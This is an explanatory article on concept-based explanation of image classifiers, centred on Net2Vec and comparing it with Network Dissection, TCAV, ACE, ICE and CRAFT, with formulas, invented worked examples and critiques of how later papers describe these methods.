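# Concept-based explanation of vision networks: Net2Vec, CRAFT and concept discovery in the final encoder block

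## What concept-based explanation aims at

Concept-based explanation techniques describe what an image network has computed in terms of things people recognise, such as fur, a saw blade or a patch of dirt. Researchers developed them as an alternative to attribution maps, which are heatmaps showing which pixels most influenced the network's output. Most of the work concerns classifiers, which take a photograph and return a score for each class on a fixed list.

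Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), in *CRAFT*, illustrate the difference with a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon. ResNet50, a classifier trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes, labels the picture "shovel". The heatmap marks the regions that influenced this output but doesn't show what a spacesuit has to do with a shovel. CRAFT, the method the paper introduces, identified the two concepts that most influenced the decision and showed where they appeared in the picture. They were dirt, which is common in ImageNet's photographs of shovels, and ski pants, which people wear to clear snow from a driveway. Fel and colleagues suggest that astronauts' trousers were probably absent from the training pictures, so the suit activated the concept for ski pants instead.

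The researchers supplied the words "dirt" and "ski pants". For each concept, CRAFT itself outputs a direction in the network's internal space and a set of image crops that score high on it. A person then has to look at the crops and decide what they have in common. Fel and colleagues admit that this is sometimes hard and leaves room for confirmation bias.

Heatmaps can also mislead people about what a network relies on. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, trained networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture. In some of the training sets, the caption was often wrong. They tested the networks on pictures without captions to estimate whether each network relied on the image or the caption. They then showed heatmaps to 50 people, who rated how much the image and the caption had each mattered. People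 got the right answer 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and were about as likely to feel very confident when wrong as when right. The experiment covered only two kinds of heatmap. Fel (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, is less critical, judging heatmaps good enough for spotting biases in simple settings but of little use in complex ones.

### The parts of the network

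Concept methods use values computed inside the network, so this paragraph defines the parts that produce them. ResNet50 in its standard form takes a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. The encoder turns this picture into internal features through some opening layers and four blocks of layers. *Assessing the Impact of Image Super Resolution on White Blood Cell Classification* (2025) describes how the grid of positions shrinks to 7 by 7 along the way while the number of channels grows. A channel is a feature detector, a small set of learned weights that slides over its input and gives a high value wherever the input matches them. The grid of values that a channel produces is its activation map.

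The last block has 2,048 channels, according to the architecture table in *Identification of Star Clusters in M31 from PAndAS Images* (2025), an astronomy paper that uses the same network. The encoder therefore turns one picture into 2,048 activation maps of 49 values each. Each value corresponds to a square of 32 by 32 pixels but depends on a wider area. The block ends with a function (ReLU) that replaces negative numbers with zero, so none of the values is negative, as some discovery methods require.

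Average pooling then reduces each activation map to its mean, leaving 2,048 numbers per image. For each of the 1,000 classes, a linear layer multiplies these numbers by that class's weights and adds up the products to get a score. The head is everything after the layer being explained. For the final block, it is just the pooling and the linear layer, while for an earlier block it also includes all the later blocks.

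Boubekki and Clemmensen (2026), in *Post-hoc Self-Explanation of CNNs*, point out that these last two operations can change places. Write $h_r$ for the 2,048 activations at position $r$ and $c_k$ for the weights of class $k$, and leave out the constant term. The score for class $k$ is then

$$y_k = \left(\frac{1}{49}\sum_{r=1}^{49} h_r\right)\cdot c_k = \frac{1}{49}\sum_{r=1}^{49}\left(h_r\cdot c_k\right)$$

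The "shovel" score for the astronaut is thus an average of 49 local shovel scores, one per position. The encoder does all the complicated computation, and the head only takes a weighted sum of its outputs. This is a large part of why the final block appeals to people who want to explain a prediction.

### Concepts and concept vectors

Nobody has a precise definition of a concept. *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations* (Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues, 2019) says that one is not easy to give and lists desirable properties instead. Examples of a concept should mean something on their own, and roughly the same thing to different people. They should resemble each other and differ from examples of other concepts. The concept should also be important, meaning that the network needs it to predict the class correctly. Importance is the only one of these properties that concerns the network rather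 than human viewers. Boubekki and Clemmensen require only that concepts be frequent or relevant patterns in the training data, with more or less meaning to a person. Most of the literature would fit a loose definition of a concept as a recurring visual pattern that a person could recognise and that some method ties to the network's activations.

The tie is usually a concept vector, a list of weights over channels, which for the last block of ResNet50 has 2,048 entries. If dirt reliably excited channels 12, 300 and 1,871 (invented numbers), its vector could have large weights on those three and zeros elsewhere. Multiplying this vector entry by entry with the activations at a position and summing the products gives a high result where all three channels respond and a low one where none does. Geometrically, the vector is a direction in a space with 2,048 axes, and the sum measures how far the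 activations extend along it. A concept represented by a single channel is the special case in which the vector has one entry of 1 and zeros everywhere else.

### Locating a concept and discovering one

The term "concept-based explanation" covers two different tasks, which are easy to confuse because both can produce a concept vector.

Locating starts from a concept that somebody has already named and illustrated. Kim and colleagues did this for a network that grades diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from 0 to 4. Doctors have names and pictures for the signs they look for, so Kim and colleagues tested whether the network's grades depended on the same signs. The match was only partial at grade 1, where a type of aneurysm typical of higher grades had a fairly strong influence. Consistent with this, the network often mistook grade 1 for grade 2. The doctor they consulted said she would like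 to tell the model to give that sign less weight at grade 1.

Discovery starts from a network and images without concept labels, and returns a set of unnamed vectors. The case for it is that people may not think of the right concept to test. When Ghorbani and colleagues ran their discovery method on the class "basketball", the most important concept was the players' jerseys, ahead of the ball. They checked 50 of the training photographs and found a jersey in 48. A shrewd tester might have guessed jerseys, but probably not the ski pants that the method found for "shovel".

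Discovered concepts come without labels, so one can check them only against a person's impression of the crops and, separately, the network's behaviour. By contrast, one can measure how well a located concept's vector does on labelled pictures that were not used to find it. A discovery method may also miss the concept one cares about, so locating is better for the doctor with a question about aneurysms.

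Net2Vec (Fong and Vedaldi, 2018) locates known concepts in a network by learning a weight for every channel from images labelled by people. CRAFT discovers concepts by factorising a matrix of activations. Net2Vec was designed to learn combinations of channels, with single channels as the comparison, so Boubekki and Clemmensen are mistaken when they describe it as probing individual neurons.

### How the methods developed

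*Network Dissection* (2017), the direct predecessor of Net2Vec, examined one channel at a time. Bau, Zhou and colleagues assembled Broden, a merged collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours and textures to objects and scenes, most of them outlined at pixel level. For each channel, they found the value that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across all the pictures. They enlarged the channel's activation map to the size of the labelled picture and kept only the area above that value. They then compared this area with the outline of every concept using intersection over union (IoU), which is the overlap of the two regions divided by the total area they cover. A channel counted as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU was above 0.04. This threshold is lenient, although Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds left the ranking of networks unchanged.

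They also tested whether single channels are worth studying. They applied random rotations to the 256 channels in the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image network, so that each new "channel" was a mixture of all the old ones. The number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. So the network's own channels match concepts better than random mixtures do, at least in that layer. But a channel that responds to something outside Broden gets a poor score, however clear its meaning. Fong and Vedaldi also objected that a layer usually has far fewer channels than the network has concepts to encode, so some concepts must be spread over several channels.

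TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), from the same year, needed no outlines at all. To test "striped", Kim and colleagues collected photographs of striped things and some random photographs, ran both sets through the network, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The concept vector $v$ is the direction at right angles to the classifier's boundary. They then measured how fast the score for a class such as "zebra" rises when the activations of a picture $x$ move a little way along $v$. This is a directional derivative:

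$$S_k(x) = \nabla h_k(f(x))\cdot v$$

Here $f(x)$ is the activations and $h_k$ is the head's score for class $k$. The TCAV score is the fraction of class-$k$ images with $S_k(x) > 0$. In one test, 30 images per concept were enough to show that "arms" mattered more to the "dumbbell" class than the other concepts tested.

A linear classifier will draw a boundary between any two sets of pictures, so even a random "concept" yields a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeated the training, typically 500 times, and kept a concept only if its scores differed reliably from 0.5. This check removed, for instance, a high score for "dotted" on zebras in one layer. It does not address another weakness, which is that the TCAV score counts only the sign of the derivative. A concept that only slightly raises the zebra output for every zebra picture still gets the maximum score. The effect is extreme in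 the final block of ResNet50, where the head is linear. Its gradient is the same for every picture, so the TCAV score for any given vector can only be 0 or 1.

ACE (Automated Concept-based Explanations) extended TCAV from locating known concepts to discovering new ones. Ghorbani and colleagues took 50 photographs of a class and cut each into about 15, 50 and 80 segments to capture textures, parts and whole objects. They resized each segment to the network's input size, ran it through the network, and clustered segments with similar activations. After removing outliers, they treated each cluster as a concept and ranked the clusters by TCAV score. People found the clusters easy to interpret. They correctly identified the one image in six that did not belong 99% of the time, compared with 97% for hand-labelled concepts.

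Later researchers objected mostly to the segments. Fel and colleagues note that a segment can belong to only one cluster, and that the plain filling around a cut-out piece can distort the activations. Boubekki and Clemmensen add that the cutting algorithm doesn't use what the encoder has learned, so ACE explains regions of the image rather than anything internal to the network. That seems slightly too harsh, since the network's activations determine which segments are grouped together. But if the cutting algorithm splits a pattern badly, ACE has no good way to recover it.

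Zhang, Madumal and colleagues (2020), in *Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors*, dropped the segments. Their framework, ICE, works directly on the last block's activations. It stacks the activations at every position of every picture into one tall table $V$, with 49 rows per picture and 2,048 columns, and approximates this table as a product:

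$$V \approx SP, \qquad S \ge 0,\; P \ge 0$$

Each row of $P$ is a concept vector, and $S$ gives the amount of each concept at each position. CRAFT adopted this method, non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF). Because the head is linear, the importance of a concept $p$ for class $k$ is $p\cdot c_k$, which is the same for every picture.

In ICE, as Zhang and colleagues describe it, all positions go into the same table and share the same $P$, so grass gets the same vector wherever it appears in a picture, provided the encoder gives it similar activations. This does not fit the claim by Fel and colleagues that ICE's concepts are tied to a location, so that grass at the top of a picture and grass at the bottom would count as two concepts.

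### Understandable to people, true of the network

ICE also made part of an explanation's quality measurable. Zhang and colleagues want explanations to have interpretability, meaning that the concepts make sense to people, and fidelity, meaning that a model rebuilt from the concepts makes the same predictions as the original. One can test fidelity by replacing $V$ with $SP$ and running the head. (Faithfulness is the broader term for how well an explanation matches what the network computes, whether or not people find it plausible.) They warn that improving interpretability can reduce fidelity and vice versa, and their own results show some of this tension. They compared NMF with k-means clustering and with principal component analysis (PCA), a standard factorisation that allows negative numbers. PCA reproduced the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and clustering did worst. They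 still favour NMF, partly because of experiments with people. Fidelity also rose with the number of concepts, which they varied from 5 to 50, but 50 concepts per class is a lot for a person to look through.

An explanation can be true but useless. The 2,048 activations and the class weights reproduce every prediction exactly, but they tell a human reader almost nothing. Bau and colleagues' rotation experiment illustrates this in a real network. Adjusting the next layer can undo the rotation, so the rotated network classifies exactly as well as before, but it has lost most of its recognisable detectors.

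The opposite failure is to find a concept that people recognize but the model doesn't use for the prediction. This is more dangerous because the explanation looks successful. For example, an encoder may respond strongly and consistently to fur, and a method may find that direction and illustrate it with crops that anyone would call fur. In the final block, fur's effect on the "shovel" score depends on the product of the fur vector and the weights for "shovel". If that product is zero, adding fur to the activations doesn't change the score, but the crops look just as convincing. Fel and colleagues call it a major concern that concepts that make sense to humans need not be the ones a model uses to classify images. In the astronaut's case, anyone can see that the crops show ski pants. To find out whether ski pants contributed to the "shovel" score, one has to remove that component from the activations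 and see whether the score drops.

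## How Net2Vec learns a vector for a labelled concept

Net2Vec works on a trained network, whose weights stay fixed. Fong and Vedaldi ran labelled images through the network, recorded the activations of one layer, and fitted a small linear model to them for each concept. The linear model's weights, one per channel, form the concept vector.

Net2Vec fitted two such models for each concept. One segments, marking which parts of a picture show the concept, and the other classifies, predicting whether the concept occurs anywhere in the picture. A concept like "dog" therefore has two vectors for the same layer, and they can differ quite a bit.

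### The network and the labelled images

Most of the experiments use AlexNet trained on ImageNet. The last of its five convolutional layers, conv5, has 256 channels, which Fong and Vedaldi call filters. Each channel produces a 13 by 13 activation map. Conv5 has far fewer channels than the final block of ResNet50 but a finer grid. Fong and Vedaldi also probed late layers of other classifiers, VGG16 and GoogLeNet, and several versions of AlexNet trained without class labels.

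Net2Vec uses activations recorded after the ReLU, so every value is zero or positive. A channel can therefore be evidence against a concept only if its weight is negative.

The images come from Broden, a dataset of over 60,000 images that Bau and colleagues named for being "broadly and densely labeled". Among its 1,197 concepts, Fong and Vedaldi list 584 objects, 468 scenes, 234 parts of objects, 47 textures, 32 materials and 11 colours. These counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some concept names belong to more than one category. Fong and Vedaldi dropped eight scenes that had no validation images, which left 1,189 concepts.

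All 1,189 concepts have image-level labels, which record only that the concept occurs in a picture. Only 682 also have pixel-level outlines, because Broden labels scenes and textures for the whole picture. Net2Vec can therefore learn a classification vector for a scene such as "bedroom", but not a segmentation vector.

### The single-channel baseline

To test whether combining channels helps, Fong and Vedaldi needed to know how well the best single channel does. They measured this with a procedure from Bau and colleagues, changing some details.

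Each channel $k$ has its own threshold $T_k$, the value that only 0.5% of its activations exceed. Separate thresholds are sensible because some channels have much larger values than others. A conv5 map has 169 positions, so a channel exceeds its threshold at fewer than one position per image on average. Usually, most images will have no activations above the threshold and a few will have a small patch of them.

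Thresholding turns the activation map $A_k(x)$ of an image $x$ into a grid of ones and zeros. Fong and Vedaldi then enlarged this grid to the size of the labelled outline by bilinear interpolation, which blends neighbouring values smoothly. The result is the channel's mask $M_k(x)$, its guess at where the concept is. They compared the masks with the true outlines $L_c(x)$ using a version of intersection over union that pools all the images:

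$$\mathrm{IoU}_{\mathrm{set}}(c; M_k, s) = \frac{\sum_{x \in X_{s,c}} |M_k(x) \cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_{x \in X_{s,c}} |M_k(x) \cup L_c(x)|}$$

The letter $s$ stands for either the training or the validation images, and $X_{s,c}$ is the subset of them that contains concept $c$.

The set IoU is calculated only on images that contain the concept, so it measures how well a mask separates the concept from its usual surroundings. It is a weaker test of whether the mask stays empty when the concept is absent. For example, if the best channel for "dog" responds just as strongly to sheep, its score falls when a sheep stands next to a dog, but a photograph with only sheep isn't counted.

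For each concept, Fong and Vedaldi chose the channel with the highest set IoU on the training images and reported its score on the validation images. Bau and colleagues did not split the images this way. Choosing the best of 256 channels and scoring it on the same images would inflate its score, especially for a concept with few examples. Fong and Vedaldi also thresholded the activation maps before enlarging them, whereas Bau and colleagues enlarged them first. They used a faster form of interpolation too, which ignores exactly which part of the image each activation depends on.

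### Segmenting with a combination of channels

The multi-channel version starts from the same grids of ones and zeros. It multiplies each channel's grid by a learned weight $w_k$, adds the grids up, and squeezes the sum into the range from 0 to 1:

$$M(x; w) = \sigma\left(\sum_{k} w_k \cdot \mathbb{I}\left(A_k(x) > T_k\right)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The indicator $\mathbb{I}$ is 1 where the channel exceeds its threshold and 0 elsewhere. The sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which can be treated as a probability. A position belongs to the predicted mask if this value is above one half.

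Suppose a layer had only three channels, and training had produced the weights (1.2, −0.8, 0.5) for "dog". These numbers are invented. The prediction at a position depends entirely on which channels are active there:

| Active channels | Sum of weights | $M$ | In the mask? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 1.7 | 0.85 | yes |
| 2 and 3 | −0.3 | 0.43 | no |
| 3 only | 0.5 | 0.62 | yes |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.9 | 0.71 | yes |
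| none | 0 | 0.50 | no |

Channel 3 is weak evidence for a dog. It is enough on its own to put a position in the mask, but channel 2 can cancel its effect. Perhaps channel 3 responds to fur in general and channel 2 to wool. The main advantage of a weighted combination is that it can represent "fur, unless it looks like wool", which a single channel cannot.

The last row follows from the formula, which has no constant term. If no channel is active at a position, the sum is zero and the output is exactly 0.5 whatever the weights are, so training can never bring that position into the mask. Such positions are probably not rare. With 256 channels that are each active 0.5% of the time, the average position in conv5 has about 1.3 active channels. If the channels were independent, 28% of positions would have none. The problem should be smaller in the final block of ResNet50, where 2,048 channels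 would give about ten active channels per position at the same rate.

Suppose the "dog" mask covers 6 grid cells in one picture, the true outline covers 8, and they share 5. Their union is 6 + 8 − 5 = 9 cells, so the IoU is 5/9, or about 0.56. In a second picture, a small dog covers 3 cells and the mask is empty. The set IoU over both pictures is 5/(9 + 3), or about 0.42, although the method missed one of the two dogs. Averaging the two pictures' scores would give 0.28. The set IoU is higher because pictures in which the concept covers a large area dominate the summed intersections and unions. Fong and Vedaldi therefore also computed the IoU of each picture separately.

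Because the activations are thresholded, the segmentation model treats a channel that barely exceeds its threshold the same as one that exceeds it ten times over. Thresholding does make the comparison with single channels fair, since a single channel is the case where one weight is 1 and all the others are 0. But a segmentation vector is only loosely a direction in activation space, because its weights were fitted to ones and zeros, while the head of the network receives the activations themselves. Taking the product of such a vector with the class weights for "shovel", as ICE does with its own concept vectors, would mix two different scales.

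### The loss and the training settings

Training adjusts the weights $w$ so that $M$ is high inside the outlines and low outside them. Fong and Vedaldi describe the quantity that they minimise as a per-pixel binary cross-entropy, the standard penalty for yes-or-no predictions, weighted by the size of the concept. The formula in the paper, with a missing bracket restored, is

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = -\frac{1}{N_{s,c}}\sum_{x \in X_{s,c}} \Big[\alpha\, M(x;w)\, L_c(x) + (1-\alpha)\,(1-M(x;w))\,(1-L_c(x))\Big]$$

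where $N_{s,c}$ is the number of images. This is not a cross-entropy, which would have $\log M$ and $\log(1-M)$ in place of $M$ and $1-M$.

Both versions favour correct predictions, but they differ in how strongly they correct large errors. Suppose the model outputs $M = 0.05$ at a position inside the dog. With logarithms, the correction to the weights is proportional to $1-M$, which is close to its maximum. Without them, it is proportional to $M(1-M)$, which is 20 times smaller here. Training on the formula as printed would therefore tend to leave the worst errors uncorrected.

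The logarithms are most likely missing from the segmentation loss because of a typesetting error. Fong and Vedaldi's *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’* gives a cross-entropy with logarithms for the classification task, although that formula lacks a minus sign, so minimising it as printed would make the classifier worse. The supplement refers to the segmentation loss but doesn't correct it. Since the description in words and the classification formula both suggest logarithms, anyone who reimplements the method should probably use them.

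The supplement defines the weighting factor $\alpha$ as 1 minus the fraction of the image that the concept covers, averaged over all training images. If the concept covers a tenth of each image, $\alpha$ is 0.9. The paper sums the fractions instead of averaging them. With 500 such images, $\alpha$ would then be 1 − 50 = −49, which makes no sense as a weight.

With that reading, the weighting gives the pixels inside the concept the same total weight as those outside. If the concept covers 10% of the area, each pixel inside counts 0.9 and each pixel outside counts 0.1. Without this weighting, a model could get a low loss by predicting "background" everywhere. For a concept that covers 1% of the picture, a pixel inside counts 99 times as much as one outside. Since 1% of a 13 by 13 grid is less than two cells, the learned vector then depends heavily on very few positions.

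Like the scoring, the loss uses only images that contain the concept. The model therefore learns to distinguish dogs from the lawns, sofas and other things that appear in photographs of dogs.

Fong and Vedaldi learned the weights by stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts them slightly after every batch of images. They used batches of 64, 30 passes through the data, a learning rate of 0.0001 and a momentum of 0.9. Each concept has only 256 weights to learn in conv5, so each fit is tiny by the standards of the field, although every layer requires 682 fits.

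### Classifying whole pictures

The classification model averages each activation map over its positions, weights the averages, adds a constant $b$ and applies the sigmoid:

$$f(x; w, b) = \sigma\left(b + \sum_k w_k \cdot \frac{1}{H W}\sum_{i=1}^{H}\sum_{j=1}^{W} A_{ijk}(x)\right)$$

$H$ and $W$ are the height and width of the map, both 13 for conv5. The output is the estimated probability that the picture contains the concept. Activations are not thresholded here, so strong ones count for more than weak ones. The constant lets the model predict that the concept is absent when activations are weak in every channel.

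This time the training data include pictures without the concept, which usually far outnumber those with it. If a concept occurs in 100 of 60,000 pictures, a model that always predicts "no" is right 99.8% of the time. Fong and Vedaldi therefore sampled pictures with and without the concept equally often during training, and measured accuracy on a balanced validation set, where guessing gives 50%. The learning rate was 0.1 for the first 15 passes and 0.01 for the other 15, much higher than for segmentation.

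The classification model, if applied to the final block of ResNet50, would use the same 2,048 averages that the head receives. A classifier for "dirt" would then have the same form as the network's formula for the "shovel" score, except for a final sigmoid. This makes classification vectors easier to relate to the network's predictions than segmentation vectors.

However, averaging discards location. An image-level label for "boat" covers the whole photograph, so a channel that responds to water can get a large positive weight because boats tend to be on water. This is less likely with the segmentation model, because most of the water lies outside the boat's outline and each such pixel pushes the weight of a water channel down. The "boat" vectors from the two tasks may therefore not mean the same thing.

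### Retraining with fewer channels

Fong and Vedaldi measured how many channels a concept needs by retraining on subsets of the channels. Counting nonzero weights isn't enough, because a vector can have 256 of them and many could be small corrections that make little difference. They first trained a model on all the channels and kept the $F$ channels with the largest absolute weights. They then discarded the old weights and trained new ones on those channels alone. For classification, they did this in the last three layers of AlexNet for 16 values of $F$ between 1 and 128. For segmentation, they used 11 values between 1 and 224 in conv5 only.

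The retraining is necessary because each weight in the full model depends on all the others. In the invented example, channel 3 has a weight of 0.5 partly because channel 2 offsets its errors. Without channel 2, the best weight for channel 3 may be lower, or even negative. In *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions*, Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) include among their baselines a simpler variant that sets all but the largest weights to zero. They mention no retraining, and skipping it could make a small set of channels look worse than it is.

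Even with retraining, the ranking may not pick the best subset. If two channels nearly always fire together, the full model can split the weight between them, and both may rank too low to be selected even though either would have been useful alone. The ranking also ignores sign, so it selects channels with large negative weights. These channels help rule a concept out, but they may not help much without the channels they were correcting.

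For these reasons, the top channel at $F=1$ can differ from the best channel in the single-channel baseline, as Fong and Vedaldi report it does in a few cases. They add that the scores can differ even when the channel is the same, because the $F=1$ model has a learned weight and the baseline has none. With only one channel and no constant term, though, only the sign of that weight, not its size, can affect whether a position's output is above one half.

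### What the labels provide

Unlike CRAFT and ACE, Net2Vec needs a list of concepts drawn up in advance and, for segmentation, an outline of each concept in every picture used. These labels make it possible to score each vector on the validation images. A high score is evidence that a weighted sum can extract information about the concept from the layer. A low score is harder to interpret, because the information might be missing, there might be too few examples, or the layer might encode the concept in a way that no weighted sum can capture. Fong and Vedaldi name this reliance on weighted sums as a limitation. No score on either task shows that the network uses the concept, since the network's head plays no part in training or scoring the vectors.

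The list also determines how specific Net2Vec's concepts can be. If Broden has one label for "car", Net2Vec learns one vector for it, even if the network represents nearby and distant cars quite differently. Mikriukov and colleagues address this by fitting a separate vector for every image. If a network depends on a concept that isn't on the list, Net2Vec can at best identify the nearest one that is. A vector for "apparel" might well respond to the astronaut's trousers, but it couldn't single out ski pants.

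## What Net2Vec found about channels and concepts

Fong and Vedaldi's 2018 study used networks that are now old: AlexNet, from 2012, and VGG16 and GoogLeNet, both from 2014. Later researchers have run Net2Vec on newer networks, including transformers and object detectors, and also found that combinations of channels work better than single channels.

### One channel against a combination

In the segmentation task, the learned combination of channels did at least as well as the best single channel for 91.6% of concepts at conv1, AlexNet's first layer, but only for 75.7% at conv5. In the classification task, the figure stayed between 85% and 90%. Gains reached 0.4 in set IoU and 0.5 in accuracy. At conv1, the best single channel for "cat", "dog", "horse", "cow", "chair" or "train" classified only 44% to 49% of validation pictures correctly, where guessing gives 50%.

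"At least as well" includes ties. The best conv1 channel for some concepts, such as "forklift" and "henhouse", has a set IoU of 0.0000, so the 91.6% may include a few cases where both methods failed.

At conv5, the combination did worse than the best channel for about 166 of the 682 concepts. A single channel is a special case of a combination, so the layer contains enough information to match the best channel, and the problem must be in how the weights were learned. Fong and Vedaldi give two reasons. Most of the concepts that failed in segmentation are tiny, filling around 1% of the picture on average, which makes training unstable on conv5's 13 by 13 grid. Others have so few examples that the weights overfit, meaning that they fit accidents of the training pictures. In the classification task, most failures had fewer than 100 training examples.

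Better training improves Net2Vec's results on small concepts. Schwalbe (2021), in *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings*, confirmed that the original settings gave an average set IoU below 0.05 for parts of objects, a score one can get by marking every pixel as part of the concept. Schwalbe switched to the Adam optimiser and a loss that directly rewards overlap, cut the batch size from 64 images to 8, and raised the learning rate tenfold. These changes considerably improved Net2Vec's results on body parts in AlexNet and VGG16, so the low scores from 2018 are poor evidence that the networks lack information about parts.

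The original loss may have caused some of the failures at conv5. Its formula lacks the logarithms of standard cross-entropy. Mikriukov and colleagues, citing source code, describe the same formula as Net2Vec's actual loss and call it a "pseudo" cross-entropy, which suggests the omission is not a misprint. They warn that training with this loss can get stuck in a poor solution.

Low resolution is a separate problem that better training can't fully solve. In GoogLeNet, Fong and Vedaldi got better segmentations from two layers with a 14 by 14 grid than from two later layers with a 7 by 7 grid. A concept's outline is hard to recover when each cell covers 32 by 32 pixels. In the classification task, where outlines don't matter, AlexNet's accuracy improved with depth up to conv5.

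### How many channels a concept needs

When Fong and Vedaldi retrained the conv5 segmentation models on only the top $F$ channels, average performance peaked at $F=8$ for parts and materials, $F=16$ for objects and $F=128$ for colours. A typical object needs about 6% of conv5's 256 channels, and a colour needs half of them. Colours perhaps need more because AlexNet learned to recognise objects, many of which come in several colours, so few of its late channels respond to a colour alone. In the classification task, performance for most categories levelled off by about 50 channels.

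Individual concepts varied a lot around these averages. Fong and Vedaldi plotted separate curves for 20 common objects. "Airplane" and "sofa" improved as they added channels. "Bird" and "cow" peaked early and then declined slightly, while "TV monitor" declined a lot. "Bottle" and "chair" did best with a single channel, but their scores were low throughout. Fong and Vedaldi think these two concepts were harder to learn because their pictures came from more than one of the datasets that make up Broden.

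Net2Vec attributes the declines to overfitting, since adding a channel can't remove information. The peak is therefore the number of channels a model can use before overfitting outweighs the benefit, and it depends on the amount of training data. With more pictures of cows, the peak for "cow" might well come at a higher number of channels. So we can't take $F=16$ as the number of channels that AlexNet itself uses to represent an object.

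### Channels that respond to several concepts

Fong and Vedaldi found 13 channels in conv5 that had a set IoU above 0.15 for several concepts, on both the training and the validation images. Here are seven of them, with their validation scores:

| Channel | Concepts and set IoU |
|---|---|
| 66 | sheep 0.21, horse 0.21, cow 0.20 |
| 109 | dog 0.19, cat 0.17 |
| 130 | cat 0.26, dog 0.15 |
| 176 | sheep 0.20, dog 0.19, cat 0.17 |
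| 32 | swimming pool 0.31, aquarium 0.26, pool table 0.26 |
| 248 | labyrinth 0.28, swirly 0.18, bicycle 0.18, steering wheel 0.15, paisley 0.15 |
| 206 | viaduct 0.17, aqueduct 0.15 |

Channel 66 seems to respond to the torso of a farm animal. It may encode three concepts, or a single concept for which Broden has no label. Fong and Vedaldi lean towards the second reading, suggesting that a channel may respond to something coherent that people haven't named. Either way, channel 66 can't distinguish a sheep from a horse on its own, but it can in combination with a channel that responds to only one of them.

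Some of the 13 cases are less impressive. A viaduct looks much like an aqueduct, and another channel's concepts are "screen", "monitor", "TV monitor" and "silver screen". Three more channels respond only to related textures, such as "dotted" and "polka-dotted". Broden labels a texture for the whole picture, so a texture's IoU is the share of the picture that the mask covers, which isn't comparable with the IoU for a horse. But this still leaves channels like 32 and 248, whose concepts have little in common beyond their appearance. Several channels can also respond to the same concept. For example, "dog" has three entries in the table.

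Fong and Vedaldi also counted how many concepts each channel was the best match for. Conv1 has only 64 channels, so an even split of the 682 segmentation concepts would give each channel 10.7, compared with 2.7 at conv5. The split is very uneven. Channel 21 in conv1 is the best match for 44 concepts, including red, pink, taillights, hats, meat and forklifts, but only six of these have an IoU above 0.04, the lenient threshold Bau and colleagues used for a detector. Channel 21 probably responds to reddish colours and is the least bad match for the rest. The 13 channels at conv5 are therefore better evidence of sharing than the long lists at conv1.

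### Net2Vec is not a single-neuron method

Some recent papers, including one by Boubekki and Clemmensen, describe Net2Vec as if it looked for one neuron per concept. In *Multi-Depth Concept Extraction for Post-Hoc Vision Encoder Explanation*, Boubekki, Fadel and Mair also associate Net2Vec with the old intuition that each neuron carries specific information, but they add that the Net2Vec paper concluded that different neurons share information.

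The description fits Network Dissection, which scored channels one at a time to measure how cleanly a network separates concepts. But even Bau and colleagues, who introduced it, expected that a concept would often align with a combination of several channels. Net2Vec's main claim is that most concepts need such a combination.

The mistake also affects comparisons between methods. Boubekki and colleagues show explanation maps for ResNet50 that they label "Net2Vec", in which each position gets the number of its most active channel out of 2,048. These maps use no labelled concepts or learned weights, so they can't show how well Fong and Vedaldi's concept vectors work.

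### Why the strongest activations mislead

Fong and Vedaldi argue that a channel's strongest activations are a poor guide to how it usually behaves, although researchers often illustrate a channel with the pictures that activate it most. If the top ten pictures for channel 66 all showed sheep, for example, a researcher might call it a sheep detector and miss that it also responds to horses and cows.

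Channel 96 in conv5 is the best single channel for "train". But when Fong and Vedaldi ranked pictures by the highest value anywhere in its activation map, the first picture of a train came 27th. When they ranked the pictures in a similar way for the learned combination of channels, most of the top ones made sense for "train", except the first and fourth. Those that made sense included some buses and a washing machine, which they consider train-like in appearance.

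Channel 96 can be the best channel for trains and still respond most strongly to 26 pictures without one, because the set IoU doesn't count pictures without a train. The ranking includes every picture but depends on a single position in each, so neither measure alone describes the channel well.

Fong and Vedaldi therefore also looked at how the IoU varies from picture to picture. For "dog", "airplane", "house", "plant" and "train", they sorted the pictures by their individual scores and automatically selected one at each decile, from poor segmentations to good ones. On each picture, they drew the mask from the best channel and the mask from the learned combination. This display is much more representative than a row of top pictures, but it still makes the masks look somewhat better than they are. The deciles cover only pictures with an IoU above zero, so if a mask missed the dog completely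 in half the pictures, none of those would appear.

### What the concept vectors have in common

Because every concept has a vector with one weight per channel, one can compare concepts with each other. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Vectors used in this way are called embeddings, and Fong and Vedaldi expected similar concepts to have similar embeddings.

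Neighbouring concepts are similar, but the kind of similarity depends on the task. The nearest neighbour of "dog" is "cat" in the segmentation task and "muzzle" in the classification task. This makes sense because segmenting a dog requires channels that respond to its body, and many of those also respond to cats. For classification, the model only has to predict whether the picture contains a dog, and a muzzle is a very good clue.

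Fong and Vedaldi also grouped the conv5 vectors by k-means clustering. In the segmentation task, "dog", "cat", "horse", "sheep" and "cow" were in the same cluster as "fur", "tail" and "muzzle". In the classification task, "boat" was grouped with "water", "sea", "sand", "land" and "mountain", as one would expect if its vector partly reflects the surroundings. In a two-dimensional plot of the classification vectors, "bird" was close to "airplane", and the indoor animals (cats and dogs) were separate from sheep, cows and horses.

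In newer experiments, Schwalbe found sensible similarities between body parts. "Hand" was close to "arm" and "foot" to "leg", while "eye" differed most from the others. The similarities were lower in later layers, which also had the best segmentation scores.

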